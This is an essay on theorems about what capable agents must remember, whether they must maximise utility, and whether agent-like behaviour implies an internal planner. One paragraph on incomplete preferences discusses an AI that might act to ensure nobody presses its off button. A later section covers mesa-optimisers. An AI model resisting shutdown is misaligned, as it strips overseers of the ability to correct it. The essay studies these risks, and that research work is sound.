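In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that sees the state perfectly but does not know which of several *domains* it is in, each with its own transition probabilities. In the causal theorem of Richens and Everitt, by contrast, the agent is told what has changed.

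Two domains have a *shared bottleneck* if every policy close enough to optimal in either one reaches a certain state with probability at least ρ, and the two domains have no best action in common there. In each domain, the best actions at that state must also be better than all others by at least Δ. If some action were good enough in both domains, the agent could take it without knowing which domain it was in.

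Suppose that the agent's score is within ε of the best possible in both domains and it reaches the bottleneck after t steps. With a discount factor of β, it must choose one of the right actions with probability at least 1 − ε/(ρβᵗΔ) in each domain. The right actions don't overlap and the agent's choice depends only on its memory and goal, so the memory must differ between domains too. The *total variation distance* between the two distributions of memory states, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap, is at least

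1 − 2ε / (ρβᵗΔ).

Yamin and colleagues tested this idea in ForkWorld, a small grid with a corridor leading to a fork. The agent's goal is to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In one domain the "up" and "down" actions work normally, and in the other they are swapped. The agent can't tell which domain it is in while it is in the corridor, but it can after one step into an arm. A memoryless agent that always takes the same action in the same cell can succeed at most half the time.

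They trained each kind of agent eight times. They then tried to predict the domain from the agent's internal activity at the fork, and trained a separate network to predict the next cell from that activity and the agent's action.

| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy in identifying the domain on later visits | Error in predicting the next cell | Error without using memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
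| Last three observations, with actions | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| Recurrent, positions only | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Recurrent, positions and actions | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.48 |

On the first visit to the fork, accuracy in identifying the domain was 0.48 for all four agents, no better than chance. An agent without memory always succeeded when it was told the domain, but a recurrent agent that was told the domain succeeded only 78% of the time. The recurrent agents therefore probably failed more because they were hard to train than because they lacked information. The agent without memory scored 0.19 instead of 0.50, which must also be due to training. Yamin and colleagues write that their theorem predicts this result, but the theorem is about what successful agents remember and doesn't cover how badly unsuccessful agents learn.

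A more serious problem with applying the theorem to ForkWorld is that it compares the agent with the best policy for each domain, which in effect already knows the domain. With the experiment's rewards and discount factor, the theorem applies only to agents that score within about 0.0095 of the best possible score, 0.89. An agent that has to guess at the fork loses about 0.019 in at least one domain, so no agent without the label can qualify. The best policies also pass the fork only once, so the theorem is about the first visit, when no memory could identify the domain. The results on later visits support the idea that success requires memory, but they don't test this theorem. Nayebi avoids the problem by comparing each bet with the best one available to an agent with the same history.

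A second theorem by Yamin and colleagues gives conditions under which a decoder can approximately recover the local transition probabilities from an agent's memory. It adds a family of probe goals whose values depend only on the next state, and assumes that some function can calculate those values from memory to within a small error. Planning with the decoded probabilities also works, provided that small errors in them cause only small errors in the plan's value.

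The assumption about memory already contains most of the conclusion, because reading off the value of "end up in the upper cell" for each action gives the probability of ending up there. The assumption also fails on the first visit to the fork, where the same history can occur in both domains but "up" leads to different cells. The proof builds the decoder by picking one example history for each memory state and copying the true probabilities from it, so the agent itself might have no way to decode its memory.

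### Storing the whole history

An informational claim can hold for a machine with no memory, like the one whose bets revealed a coin's bias. A memory claim requires a difference inside the agent, which rules out some of these machines. It can also hold when the exact probabilities can't be recovered. For example, simple bets don't reveal whether a box is red with probability 0.6 or 0.9. But if an agent has seen evidence that one box is probably red and another is probably blue, and the boxes now look the same, it must remember which is which to bet well on both.

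However, the theorems require only that memory distinguish certain histories, and a complete record distinguishes all of them. In the earlier notation, a complete record has M(h) = h, so M(h) and M(h′) differ whenever h and h′ do. A robot that saves all its camera footage and actions meets the requirement even if it never consults them and acts at random. A language model that can look back over a whole conversation also meets it.

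Claims about what an agent's memory must distinguish are more informative when the memory is small. A robot with one byte of memory has 256 possible memory states. With two possible actions and two possible camera readings per step, there are 1,024 possible histories after five steps, so some histories must share a memory state. The robot will do badly if too many histories that share a state call for opposite bets.

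## Utility functions and other forms of goal

Two robots with the same memories and predictions can still act differently because they have different goals. Most theory assumes that a capable agent has a utility function and acts to maximise its expected value. The best-known case for this assumption is the coherence argument, which Eliezer Yudkowsky presents in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*. The argument is supposed to show that an agent would lose out by doing anything else.

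### The coherence argument

Suppose the mopping robot prefers the kitchen to the hall, the hall to the study and the study to the kitchen, and that it will use 1% of its battery to move to a room it prefers. Starting in the kitchen, it moves to the study, then the hall, then back to the kitchen. It has used 3% of its battery to end up where it began, and is ready to set off again. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades that an agent accepts one at a time but that leaves it worse off overall. Staying in the kitchen dominates the robot's strategy.

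Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides the argument into three premises:

1. If an agent's preferences violate any of the standard axioms of expected utility, someone can offer it a series of trades that leads to a certain loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps to predict what it will do.

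The first two premises imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility, and the third makes that conclusion useful. The second premise is plausible because developers are likely to work on making AI competent, and a system that others can easily exploit is not very competent. This is a claim about selection, which penalises only losses that actually occur. If the house has no door between the kitchen and the study, the robot can never complete a lap, so its circular preferences cause no loss.

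### What the theorems assume and derive

The axioms come from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about lotteries, which are sets of outcomes with known probabilities. There are four:

- *Completeness*: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
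- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, when it would otherwise get the same Z in both cases.
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

An agent satisfies all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. For example, if a robot satisfies the axioms and prefers the kitchen to the study, we can assign the kitchen a utility of 1 and the study a utility of 0. If the robot is indifferent between the hall and a 70% chance of the kitchen (with the study otherwise), the hall has a utility of 0.7. The robot must then prefer a coin toss between the kitchen and the hall, which has an expected utility of 0.85, to an 80% chance of the kitchen (with the study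 otherwise), which has an expected utility of 0.8.

The theorem is not about losses, and money pumps are separate arguments for its axioms. For independence, suppose that a robot prefers the hall to a gamble with an 80% chance of the kitchen and a 20% chance of the study. It also prefers a 20% chance of the kitchen to a 25% chance of the hall, with the study otherwise in both cases. These preferences violate independence, because a 25% chance of playing the gamble, with the study otherwise, is a 20% chance of the kitchen. The robot starts with a 25% chance of the hall and gives up 1% of its battery to replace the hall with the gamble. If the 25% chance comes up, it gives up another 1% to have the hall after all. Either way, it ends up in the room it would have reached without trading, with less battery.

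A robot that looked ahead would see that the first trade was pointless. Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book on money pumps gives arguments that also apply to agents that plan ahead, but its arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness.

Continuity is the weakest point of the first premise, because even the best argument for it doesn't show that violating it leads to a certain loss. Suppose that a robot prefers the kitchen to the hall but will not accept any risk of falling downstairs, however small, for a chance of the kitchen. Given a further assumption about small costs, it will give up 1% of its battery to avoid a one-in-a-billion risk of falling, just as it would to avoid a 10% risk. This may be foolish, but the robot does get a lower risk of falling in return. Bales calls this "quasi-exploitation" and doubts that advanced AI would necessarily avoid it.

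Leonard Savage's theorem also derives expected utility from axioms about preferences, but it does not take the probabilities as given. The agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world, and an observer can infer the agent's probabilities from its choices. For example, if the robot would rather win a full charge when the floor is dirty than win one when the floor is clean, it must think that the floor is probably dirty. The derivation assumes that the agent has preferences between all possible acts, including any that combine the consequences of one act in some states with those of another in the rest. Many of these combined acts are impossible to perform.

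Of the three theorems, only the *complete class theorem*, which originated with Abraham Wald, is about dominated strategies. It starts with a score for each action in each state and policies that map observations to actions. The table applies it to one step of the mopping robot's original problem, using the camera that reads "dirty" on 90% of dirty floors and 20% of clean ones.

| Policy | Score on a dirty floor | Score on a clean floor | Best if the prior probability of dirt is |
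|---|---|---|---|
| Always mop | 0.60 | 0.80 | above 0.57 |
| Mop if the camera reads "dirty" | 0.54 | 0.88 | between 0.04 and 0.57 |
| Always wait | 0 | 0.90 | below 0.04 |
| Mop if the camera reads "clean" | 0.06 | 0.82 | never |

The second policy dominates the fourth. Every policy except the fourth is best for some prior, and the theorem proves that this is true of undominated policies in general when there are finitely many states and policies. The theorem takes the scores as given, so it derives the agent's probabilities but not its goal.

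All three theorems lead to the same type signature. The agent has a probability distribution P over states s and a utility function u over outcomes, and it chooses the action a that maximises

Σₛ P(s) u(outcome of a in s).

This is a claim about behaviour. A robot with its camera wired to its mop could follow the second policy in the table without storing a probability or a utility.

### Utility functions over histories

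Rohin Shah's objection is to the third premise. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises it in two steps: any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising a utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The first step has a short proof. For any policy, let

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

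Summed over time, this gives the policy the maximum score and every departure from it a lower one. A robot that only twitches therefore perfectly maximises a utility function that rewards twitching.

The construction needs a small change for robots that can break. Suppose the policy drives a robot downstairs on the third step, ending the run with a score of 3. A different third action would lose one point but let the robot score more later, so the policy would not maximize the score. Awarding no points after the first departure from the policy fixes this.

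By the same reasoning, the robot that circles between rooms is also coherent, because its behaviour maximises a utility function that rewards laps. Shah accepts that the argument becomes informative with a further assumption, such as a resource that the agent does not value for its own sake. Battery charge can play this role. Suppose that the robot's utility depends only on which room it is in and how much charge it has, and that more charge is always better. Writing K, S and H for the kitchen, study and hall, one lap from a full battery implies

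u(K, 100) < u(S, 99) < u(H, 98) < u(K, 97) < u(K, 100),

which is impossible. The assumption excludes the utility of laps because it does not let utility depend on how the robot came to be in the kitchen.

Money plays the same role for a trader as stored energy does for many organisms. Other systems have no obvious equivalent. Alex Turner has proved that, for most randomly chosen reward functions, far-sighted optimal policies tend towards states that keep more final outcomes within reach. Wentworth suggests that access to these outcomes might substitute for money in such systems.

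Another defence of the coherence argument is that training usually rewards results, so it would eliminate a robot that wasted its battery on laps. This seems right, but the goal-directedness then comes from what the training rewards, not from coherence. In a reply to Shah published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace argued that coherence arguments can still make some behaviours more likely than others, even if they rule none out. The theorems do not show the size of this effect, which depends on what the selection process rewards and how strongly.

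### What a goal takes as input

How much a utility function can explain depends on what it takes as input. If a floor can be clean or dirty and an agent chooses between two actions at each of ten steps, a utility function over final states assigns 2 numbers. One over sequences of states assigns 1,024, and one that also includes the actions assigns about a million. A utility function over final states cannot express a preference for both a clean floor and a quiet morning, while one over full histories can explain any behavior.

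Wentworth pointed out that utility in the coherence theorems is over the outcomes of bets, but that an agent often cannot bet on whole states of the world. Edouard Harris suggested in a comment that the theorems could still model the agent as betting on lotteries over those states. Wentworth replied that the probabilities in the lotteries would need separate justification and might not be the agent's own.

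Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger's *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* distinguishes goals by whether they are about the environment, the agent's observations, its internal state or its actions. The table adapts these categories to the mopping robot and adds one for trajectories.

| Input | Example of a goal | Behaviour that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | The camera reads "clean" | Tapes a photograph of a clean floor over the lens |
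| State of the world | The floor is clean at noon | Cleans at any hour, even if it wakes the baby |
| Trajectory | The floor gets clean without anyone waking | Waits until the baby is up |
| The robot's own actions | It mops once an hour | Mops a clean floor |
| A variable in its world model | The floor is hygienic | Changes its routine when it learns about germs |

The distinction between states and trajectories depends on how someone describes the world. If the state includes a record of who woke up and when, the robot's trajectory goal is also a goal about the final state. Adding enough records turns every preference over histories into a preference over states, so Shah's objection applies again.

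Wentworth thinks human values, such as a friend's happiness, mostly belong in the last row of the table, and nobody can bet on them directly. Such goals also depend on the agent's model. If the robot's model has a single variable for cleanliness and later splits it into stains and germs, the old goal does not determine how much each should count.

To describe goals over the world itself instead of over bets, Wentworth uses an equivalence between maximising utility and minimising description length. Given a utility u(x) for each outcome x, define a probability distribution

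M(x) = 2^{u(x)} / Z, where Z = Σₓ 2^{u(x)}.

An efficient code gives likely outcomes short descriptions and unlikely ones long descriptions. The ideal code for M uses −log₂ M(x) = log₂ Z − u(x) bits for outcome x, so

expected length = log₂ Z − expected utility.

The agent therefore maximises expected utility by minimising the expected length of the world's description in this code. Suppose that a clean floor has a utility of 2, a scuffed one 1 and a dirty one 0. Then Z = 7, and the three outcomes take 0.81, 1.81 and 2.81 bits to describe. Mopping a dirty floor, which leaves it clean with probability 0.8 and dirty otherwise, has an expected utility of 1.6 and an expected length of 1.21 bits. Leaving it dirty takes 2.81 bits, so mopping saves 1.6 bits, which equals the gain in expected utility.

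The distribution M describes what the robot is trying to bring about, not what it believes. The expected length is the sum of two terms: the entropy of the outcome and a measure of how far the outcome's distribution is from M. Conant and Ashby's regulator minimises only the entropy, so it could succeed by tipping mud on the floor every time, which the second term penalises.

Every utility function for which Z is finite has a code of this kind, so the equivalence does not make any goal more likely than another. Wentworth hopes the equivalence's link to compression will eventually lead to a selection theorem about goals.

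### Incomplete preferences

Elliott Thornley objects to the coherence argument's first premise. He examined the theorems alignment researchers had cited and found that none showed an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both assume completeness, and the complete class theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences over actions in each state.

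An agent offered two options has to do something, but this does not make its preferences complete, because there are two ways to have no preference. Suppose the robot has time to clean either the kitchen (K) or the garden path (G), and prefers neither. If it is *indifferent*, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option, whereas if it has a *preferential gap*, some improvements will not. For example, let K⁻ be cleaning the kitchen but missing a stain. The robot prefers K to K⁻ but may have no preference between G and either of them. No utility function fits this pattern, because G would need the same utility as both K and K⁻, while K would need a higher utility than K⁻.

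The money pump for completeness exploits the gap. The robot starts with K and can swap it for G, then swap G for K⁻. Its preferences permit it to make or refuse either trade, but if it makes both, it gets K⁻ when it could have had K. Thornley proposes that such an agent never choose anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Having given up K, the robot will then not accept K⁻. He argues that this policy protects the agent from every money pump for completeness. The policy also never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades are coming and can work out what it would do later.

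Shah replied that a small coherence theorem does exist. If an agent names a price for switching between any two worlds and no one can pump money out of it, some of its preferences must be transitive. But the theorem assumes complete preferences, since the agent can price every switch, and it does not derive expected utility. Shah agreed that completeness was open to doubt.

Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness does work if the aim is only to predict how an AI will behave, but he leaves the argument for another occasion. Thornley's policy requires, at least, that the agent remember what it has turned down. A robot considering K⁻ in place of G has to know whether it gave up K to get G. Without that memory, it would have to either complete its preferences or give up some freedom to trade. Selection for avoiding losses could therefore lead to better memory instead of a utility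 function.

### Markets and committees

Financial markets are a standard example of a system from which it is hard to extract free money, yet a market generally has no single utility function. Suppose Ana and Ben are the only traders in a market with 100 packets of coffee and 100 of tea. Ana always spends two-thirds of her wealth on coffee and the rest on tea, and Ben does the reverse. If Ana has 80% of the wealth, the two traders together spend 60% of their wealth on coffee and 40% on tea, so a packet of coffee trades for 1.5 packets of tea. If Ben has 80%, a packet of coffee trades for only 0.67 packets of tea.

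Now an outsider offers to swap one packet of coffee for one of tea, or the reverse. The first market takes coffee and the second takes tea, although both hold 100 packets of each. A utility function over the market's total holdings would have to rate 101 coffees and 99 teas both above and below 100 of each. The markets choose differently because of who owns what, which is a hidden internal state. Economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent. Some markets do have a representative agent, such as those in which every trader follows the Kelly criterion.

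*Why Subagents?* generalises from markets to committees in which each member has a utility function and can veto any change. Suppose that one part of the robot scores the kitchen and another scores the garden path. The pairs give the kitchen score first:

K = (2, 0), K⁻ = (1, 0), G = (0, 1).

The robot makes a change only if neither score falls and at least one rises. It will swap K⁻ for K, since the kitchen score rises and the other stays the same. It will not swap K for G, or G for K, because either swap would lower one of the scores. This reproduces the preferential gap described above, which no single utility function can represent.

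Such a committee exists for any finite set of options if the preferences contain no cycles. Each member ranks all the options, and the system prefers one option to another exactly when every member does. Two rankings are enough for the robot: G, K, K⁻ and K, K⁻, G. Mathematicians call the smallest number of rankings needed the *order dimension* of the preferences.

The argument also covers preferences that depend on the past. The post's example is a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. Splitting "New York" into two internal states, one for each route, makes the preferences consistent. The traveller can't move directly from one of these states to the other, just as traders don't spontaneously redistribute their wealth.

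*Why Subagents?* proves the result only for choices without uncertainty, and conjectures that adding uncertainty would give a committee of Bayesian expected utility maximisers. Nau's *The shape of incomplete preferences* comes close to proving this for preferences that do not depend on the past. Nau removes completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and derives a set of expected utilities instead of one. He needs a further axiom to give every member its own probability distribution and utility function. Because Nau assumes axioms, including one that plays the role of independence, his result does not show that a system must have this form to avoid exploitation.

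The post suggests that humans behave more like such a committee than like a single maximiser. This is still a claim about behaviour. The two scores describe which trades the robot accepts, but the robot might not have two separate parts that store them.

### Agreements between subagents

A committee with vetoes avoids guaranteed losses but can miss guaranteed gains. Suppose the robot has K and can swap it for G, then swap G for K⁺, in which it cleans the kitchen and also wipes the table. The kitchen member vetoes the first swap, so the robot never reaches K⁺.

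Wentworth and David Lorell returned to this problem in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which argues that incomplete preferences lead agents to play dominated strategies. The members of a committee can often do better by making an agreement in advance. Suppose that a coin toss will decide which of two offers the robot gets:

- heads: the kitchen score rises by 5 and the garden score falls by 1;
- tails: the garden score rises by 5 and the kitchen score falls by 1.

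If each member can veto an offer, the robot refuses both. If the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each expects to gain 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. The robot then acts as if it maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, with any weight between 1/6 and 5/6 on the kitchen. More generally, if the members share the same probabilities and can choose plans at random, any plan they cannot jointly improve on maximises some weighted sum. Selection for systems that take such gains would therefore favour those that look more like a single maximiser.

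This depends on whether the members can keep an agreement. After the coin lands heads, the garden member would prefer to back out. Traders can sign contracts to prevent this. Organs in a body cannot, but evolution selects whole animals, so it can favour bodies whose parts already behave as if they had agreed.

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes the claim that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies. It proposes a rule, *Dynamic Strong Maximality*, under which an agent considers whole plans and rejects a plan if it prefers another available one. The post proves that agents following this rule don't accept certain losses or miss certain gains, even under uncertainty.

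The coin toss shows how this is possible. The robot has four plans, with these expected changes to the kitchen and garden scores:

| Plan | Kitchen | Garden |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both | 2 | 2 |
| Accept only on heads | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only on tails | −0.5 | 2.5 |

Accepting both offers is better on each score than refusing both, so the rule excludes refusing both. It permits the other three plans, and the robot still has no fixed rate for trading one score for the other. The veto led to the dominated plan, and a robot can drop the veto without completing its preferences.

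A remaining worry is that such an agent might come to behave as if its preferences were complete, which the post calls *trammelling*. According to the post, an agent that knows its future options is only carrying out a plan that it was free not to choose. A thirsty, hungry mule that sets off towards the hay has not come to prefer hay to water by doing so. If the agent discovers options it had not considered, its past choices can restrict later ones, but only to a limited extent. If preference and comparability are transitive and there are no chance events, the agent can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups of mutually comparable options. K, K⁻ and G form two groups, so the robot can always choose either K or G.

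One commenter thought this only moved the problem to the moment the agent picks a plan, since it then acts as if it had complete preferences. This matters because Thornley mainly wants to use incomplete preferences to build an AI that neither resists nor seeks shutdown. If the AI picks a plan in which nobody presses the off button, it might act to make sure that nobody does. The objection seems strong here, because people who may need to shut the AI down care about what it does, even if its preferences left it free to pick another plan. The objection is weaker as a defense of the coherence argument, which was supposed to show that an agent needs a single utility function from the start to avoid losses.

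### Goals are harder to recover than world models

The results about goals are weaker than those about world models. Richens and colleagues can recover an agent's transition probabilities from its policy because they supply the goals and see how the agent pursues each one. Their method therefore doesn't show what the agent would do if nobody supplied a goal. For example, two robots could choose perfectly for every goal in the proof, but when given no goal, one might mop the floor while the other spilt things on it.

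When the goal is unknown, beliefs and desires can be hard to separate. Suppose that mopping works with probability p, a clean floor is worth v to the robot and mopping costs c. The robot mops a dirty floor if

p × v > c.

A robot with p = 0.8 and v = 1 makes the same choice at every cost as one with p = 0.4 and v = 2. To tell them apart, an observer needs a different kind of choice, such as one between a full charge if the next mopping works and a 60% chance of a full charge. The first robot bets on the mopping, and the second takes the 60% chance. Savage's theorem relies on many choices of this kind.

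Selection for good performance across many tasks pushes different agents towards similar models, because an accurate model helps with almost any goal. It doesn't similarly push them towards the same goal, since agents with different goals might all perform well in training. The most direct evidence about what a system wants therefore probably comes from the choices it makes when nobody has told it what to pursue.

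### The preferences of language models

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such evidence in language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred, with the options in both orders. They then fitted a model in which each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

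Φ((μₓ − μ_y) / √(σₓ² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, a language model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this description better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sets of three outcomes produced a cycle of preferences, compared with 25% if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. When answering open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

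These results are good evidence that the models' answers have a consistent order, which the method did not guarantee. They are weaker evidence for completeness, because a model that must pick one of two options cannot express a preferential gap. An even split between the options could reflect either a gap or indifference. Testing for a gap would require making one option slightly better and checking whether the split changed.

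It is also unclear how stable these preferences are. When Sofroniew and colleagues strengthened emotion-related patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model's preferences among tasks changed. A utility function fitted in one internal state might therefore not predict choices in another. As with a market, describing the system might require a hidden state or more than one utility function.

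## Whether agent-like behaviour requires a planner inside

Researchers can fit a utility function to a language model's answers without learning whether the model compares options before it answers. In 2019 Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He did not regard a giant look-up table as an immediate counterexample, because running an agent might be the only way to fill one in. In his longer version of the conjecture, the architecture may be in the program itself, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to someone's attention.

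### Three separate parts

Wentworth (2022), in *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem*, requires the architecture to be in the system itself. He starts with a system that robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small share of their possible states. He hopes to show that such a system very likely contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 as the system grows or the selection gets stronger. The robustness condition matters for cases such as a virus, which, as Alex Flint pointed out in a comment, steers a whole population towards coughing. Another commenter replied that immune systems adapt, so a virus that doesn't evolve will not keep this up.

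Wentworth describes the parts by what goes in and out of them:

- The *search process* takes in a goal, from a fairly broad range of possible goals, and returns a plan that achieves it or scores well on it. It need not list every action.
- The *world model* takes in observations, updates itself, and answers the search process's queries.
- The *goal* is what the rest of the system passes to the search process, and it probably refers to variables in the world model.

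Each subsystem may exchange information with everything else only through these channels, which together form a *Markov blanket* around it. Random noise, such as a cosmic ray that flips a bit, doesn't count as a breach. If the mopping robot has these parts, an engineer could replace the goal "kitchen clean by noon" with "hall clean by noon", change nothing else, and get a sensible plan for the hall.

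Wentworth gives no credit for results about behavioural equivalence, and he names the coherence theorems and the good regulator theorem as examples. He would also reject a proof that assumes the environment has no hidden state. The theorem of Richens and colleagues is about behavioural equivalence and makes that assumption, so it would not qualify, although it was never meant to solve this problem.

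### Altair's formalisation

Altair (2024), in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, tries to say what a theorem would look like. At each step the environment emits an observation, 0 or 1, and the policy updates its memory and returns an action, also 0 or 1. Let perf(π, t) measure how well policy π has done after t steps across a whole class of environments, and let len(π) be the length of its description. Altair keeps only the policies that are both good and short:

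POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}.

Raising r for a fixed t would eventually exclude every policy, so he replaces r with δ, the shortfall from ideal performance. The limit n must also be large enough to admit at least one real agent, by which he means a policy with a world model, a planning module and a representation of its values.

A last function, struct(π), runs from 0 for a look-up table to 1 for an ideal agent. The hoped-for theorem would supply a function ε such that every policy that passes the filter satisfies

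struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n).

Someone who knew a network's size, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate a minimum for how agent-like it is inside. The statement is trivially true if ε is always 1, so ε has to shrink towards 0 as t grows and the shortfall vanishes. (Altair's post has δ going to infinity, which looks like a slip left over from r.)

Altair says that this is not yet even a conjecture, because perf, len and struct have types but no definitions. Struct is the hardest to define. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure*, a post from the same project, compares programs that sort lists. Quicksort and insertion sort give identical outputs by different methods, while a recursive rewrite of insertion sort has quite different code but still seems to be insertion sort. A useful definition of struct would have to count both versions of insertion sort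 as having the same structure. The post also warns that a convenient definition could make the theorem a tautology.

The results Altair and his collaborators have proved since then are about information. Cifuentes, a fellow at Altair's research group Dovetail, extended the recovery of world models to agents that choose at random or cannot see the state. Harwood and colleagues, including Altair, showed that an optimal policy carries n log₂ m bits about its environment, and they explicitly set questions of architecture aside. Carrying that much information does not require any agent structure. A memoryless policy is a table with n rows, and each row takes log₂ m bits to write down, so the table holds exactly n log₂ m bits.

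Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* still calls the idea a "pre-formal conjecture". The group would welcome a disproof, because systems that perform reliably without being agents internally might be safer to build.

### A table, a planner and a one-line rule

The limit on length is there to exclude look-up tables. With one row for every sequence of up to t observations, a table has

2 + 4 + … + 2ᵗ = 2ᵗ⁺¹ − 2

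rows, each holding a one-bit action. A planner for the mopping robot with a camera needs eight numbers: four transition probabilities, two for the camera, the reward and the cost of mopping. At 32 bits each they take up 256 bits. Suppose that the code for Bayes' rule and for looking ahead takes another 10,000. The table is shorter for 12 steps, at 8,190 bits, but longer from 13 steps on, at 16,382. For 30 steps it needs about two billion bits, while the planner has hardly grown. The planner pays in time instead. With two actions and two readings per step, looking ten steps ahead means checking about a million branches.

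A limit of, say, 20,000 bits excludes the table at 14 steps or more, but the planner isn't the only policy that fits within it. The rule "mop first, then mop whenever the camera reads 'dirty'" also fits. This rule has no world model and does no search, yet with the robot's original numbers it departs from the best policy only after at least five "dirty" readings in a row, which is rare. It is also far shorter than the planner, so tightening the limit would exclude the planner first.

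In a similar example from Altair, the environments are mazes without loops, and the rule "stay against the left wall" always reaches the end. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* gives the example of adding two ten-digit numbers, which would take a table of 10²⁰ entries but can be done by a short algorithm. That algorithm doesn't plan either. Ruling out tables shows that a policy has *some* compact structure, but whether that structure must be a planner depends on the environments.

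### Choosing at run time

The mopping rule would fail in a house where the camera's labels were reversed, and a fixed rule that worked there would fail in the ordinary house. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) that such variety favours systems that work out what to do on the spot. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches internally, using an objective that it explicitly represents. A trained system that does this is a *mesa-optimiser*, the inner optimiser of earlier sections.

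They measure optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining policies, so picking one policy out of 1,024 takes ten. Suppose that there are N kinds of house, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend. It can spend f(x) of them on finding a system that does x bits of its own optimising in whichever house it enters. The rest goes on tuning the system's fixed responses, and has to be divided among all N kinds. If training maximises the total for each house, it chooses

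x* = argmaxₓ [(P − f(x)) / N + x], with f(x) ≤ P.

The division by N applies only to the tuning, because a system that chooses at run time can put all its effort into the house it is in. For example, P might be 1,000 and f(x) might be 10x².

| Kinds of house | Best x | Bits per house | Bits per house from tuning alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

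With 20 kinds of house, run-time choice barely helps. With 200, training should spend everything on it.

The unproved premise is that f doesn't depend on N. Hubinger and colleagues state it in a footnote and defend it by arguing that optimisation is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere, though they grant that the independence won't be complete. But a planner also needs a model that is accurate in every house it might enter, and such a model may well be harder to find when there are more kinds of house. If f(x) = 0.5Nx², which agrees with the earlier formula at N = 20, the total becomes 1,000/N − 0.5x² + x. The best x is then 1 for 20, 100 or 200 kinds of house, so greater variety doesn't favour more run-time choice.

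The argument also only works if the system's observations show which choice is right for the current house. Wentworth describes a full formalisation as a promising research direction.

An agent can choose its actions at run time without searching. *When does external behaviour imply internal structure* gives another example, in which one of two buttons raises a counter, and which one does so varies. An agent can press a button, see what happens, remember one bit and follow a fixed rule from then on, which lets it adapt to its environment without comparing predicted outcomes.

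Hubinger and colleagues' second argument is based on compression. A route through a maze with 1,000 three-way junctions takes about 1,585 bits to write down, while a program that solves any maze stays the same size however long the maze is. Strong selection for short programs could therefore produce a general maze-solver from training on a single maze. This is plausible, but following the left wall is also a short program, so the argument again holds only for mazes that such tricks can't solve.

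### Planners that are hard to find

Some systems plan without keeping the three parts that Wentworth asks for. For example, a robot could plan once in each new house, store the result and follow it until somebody moves the furniture, when it would need to plan again. An engineer who examined the robot in its first week would find a planner at work, but in the second week would see only stored responses.

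A manufacturer could go further, train a small network to copy the planner's choices, and ship only the copy. This is not a counterexample to Garrabrant's version of the conjecture, because a planner helped produce the copy. Wentworth's version needs a premise that excludes the copy. Altair suggests requiring good performance in a larger class of environments, because any finite table will lack rows for some of them. That helps, but a planner with a limited model will also fail in some environments, so the test can only show that one system performs well in more of them than the other.

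Flint's comments contain the hardest case, an agent that begins with any plan and repeats three steps:

1. Draw several possible world models at random.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly in the direction each model favours, giving more weight to models with higher scores.

If models in which mopping works fit the evidence three times as well as the others, they have three times as much influence on the plan. Flint argues that this process reaches the same plan as an agent that forms explicit beliefs and then plans with them. But nothing in the process's memory represents its overall beliefs, so there is no lasting world model to query. He concedes that the process generally needs more computation, and suggests that the theorem worth proving is that the most efficient agents must keep modelling and planning separate.

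A limit on program length would not exclude Flint's agent, whose program is short, but a limit on running time might. However, Hubinger and colleagues expect time limits to favour heuristics worked out in advance over any kind of search. A proof would therefore require conditions under which search is worth the time it takes but tangled search is not, and nobody seems to have identified them.

### Planning in trained networks

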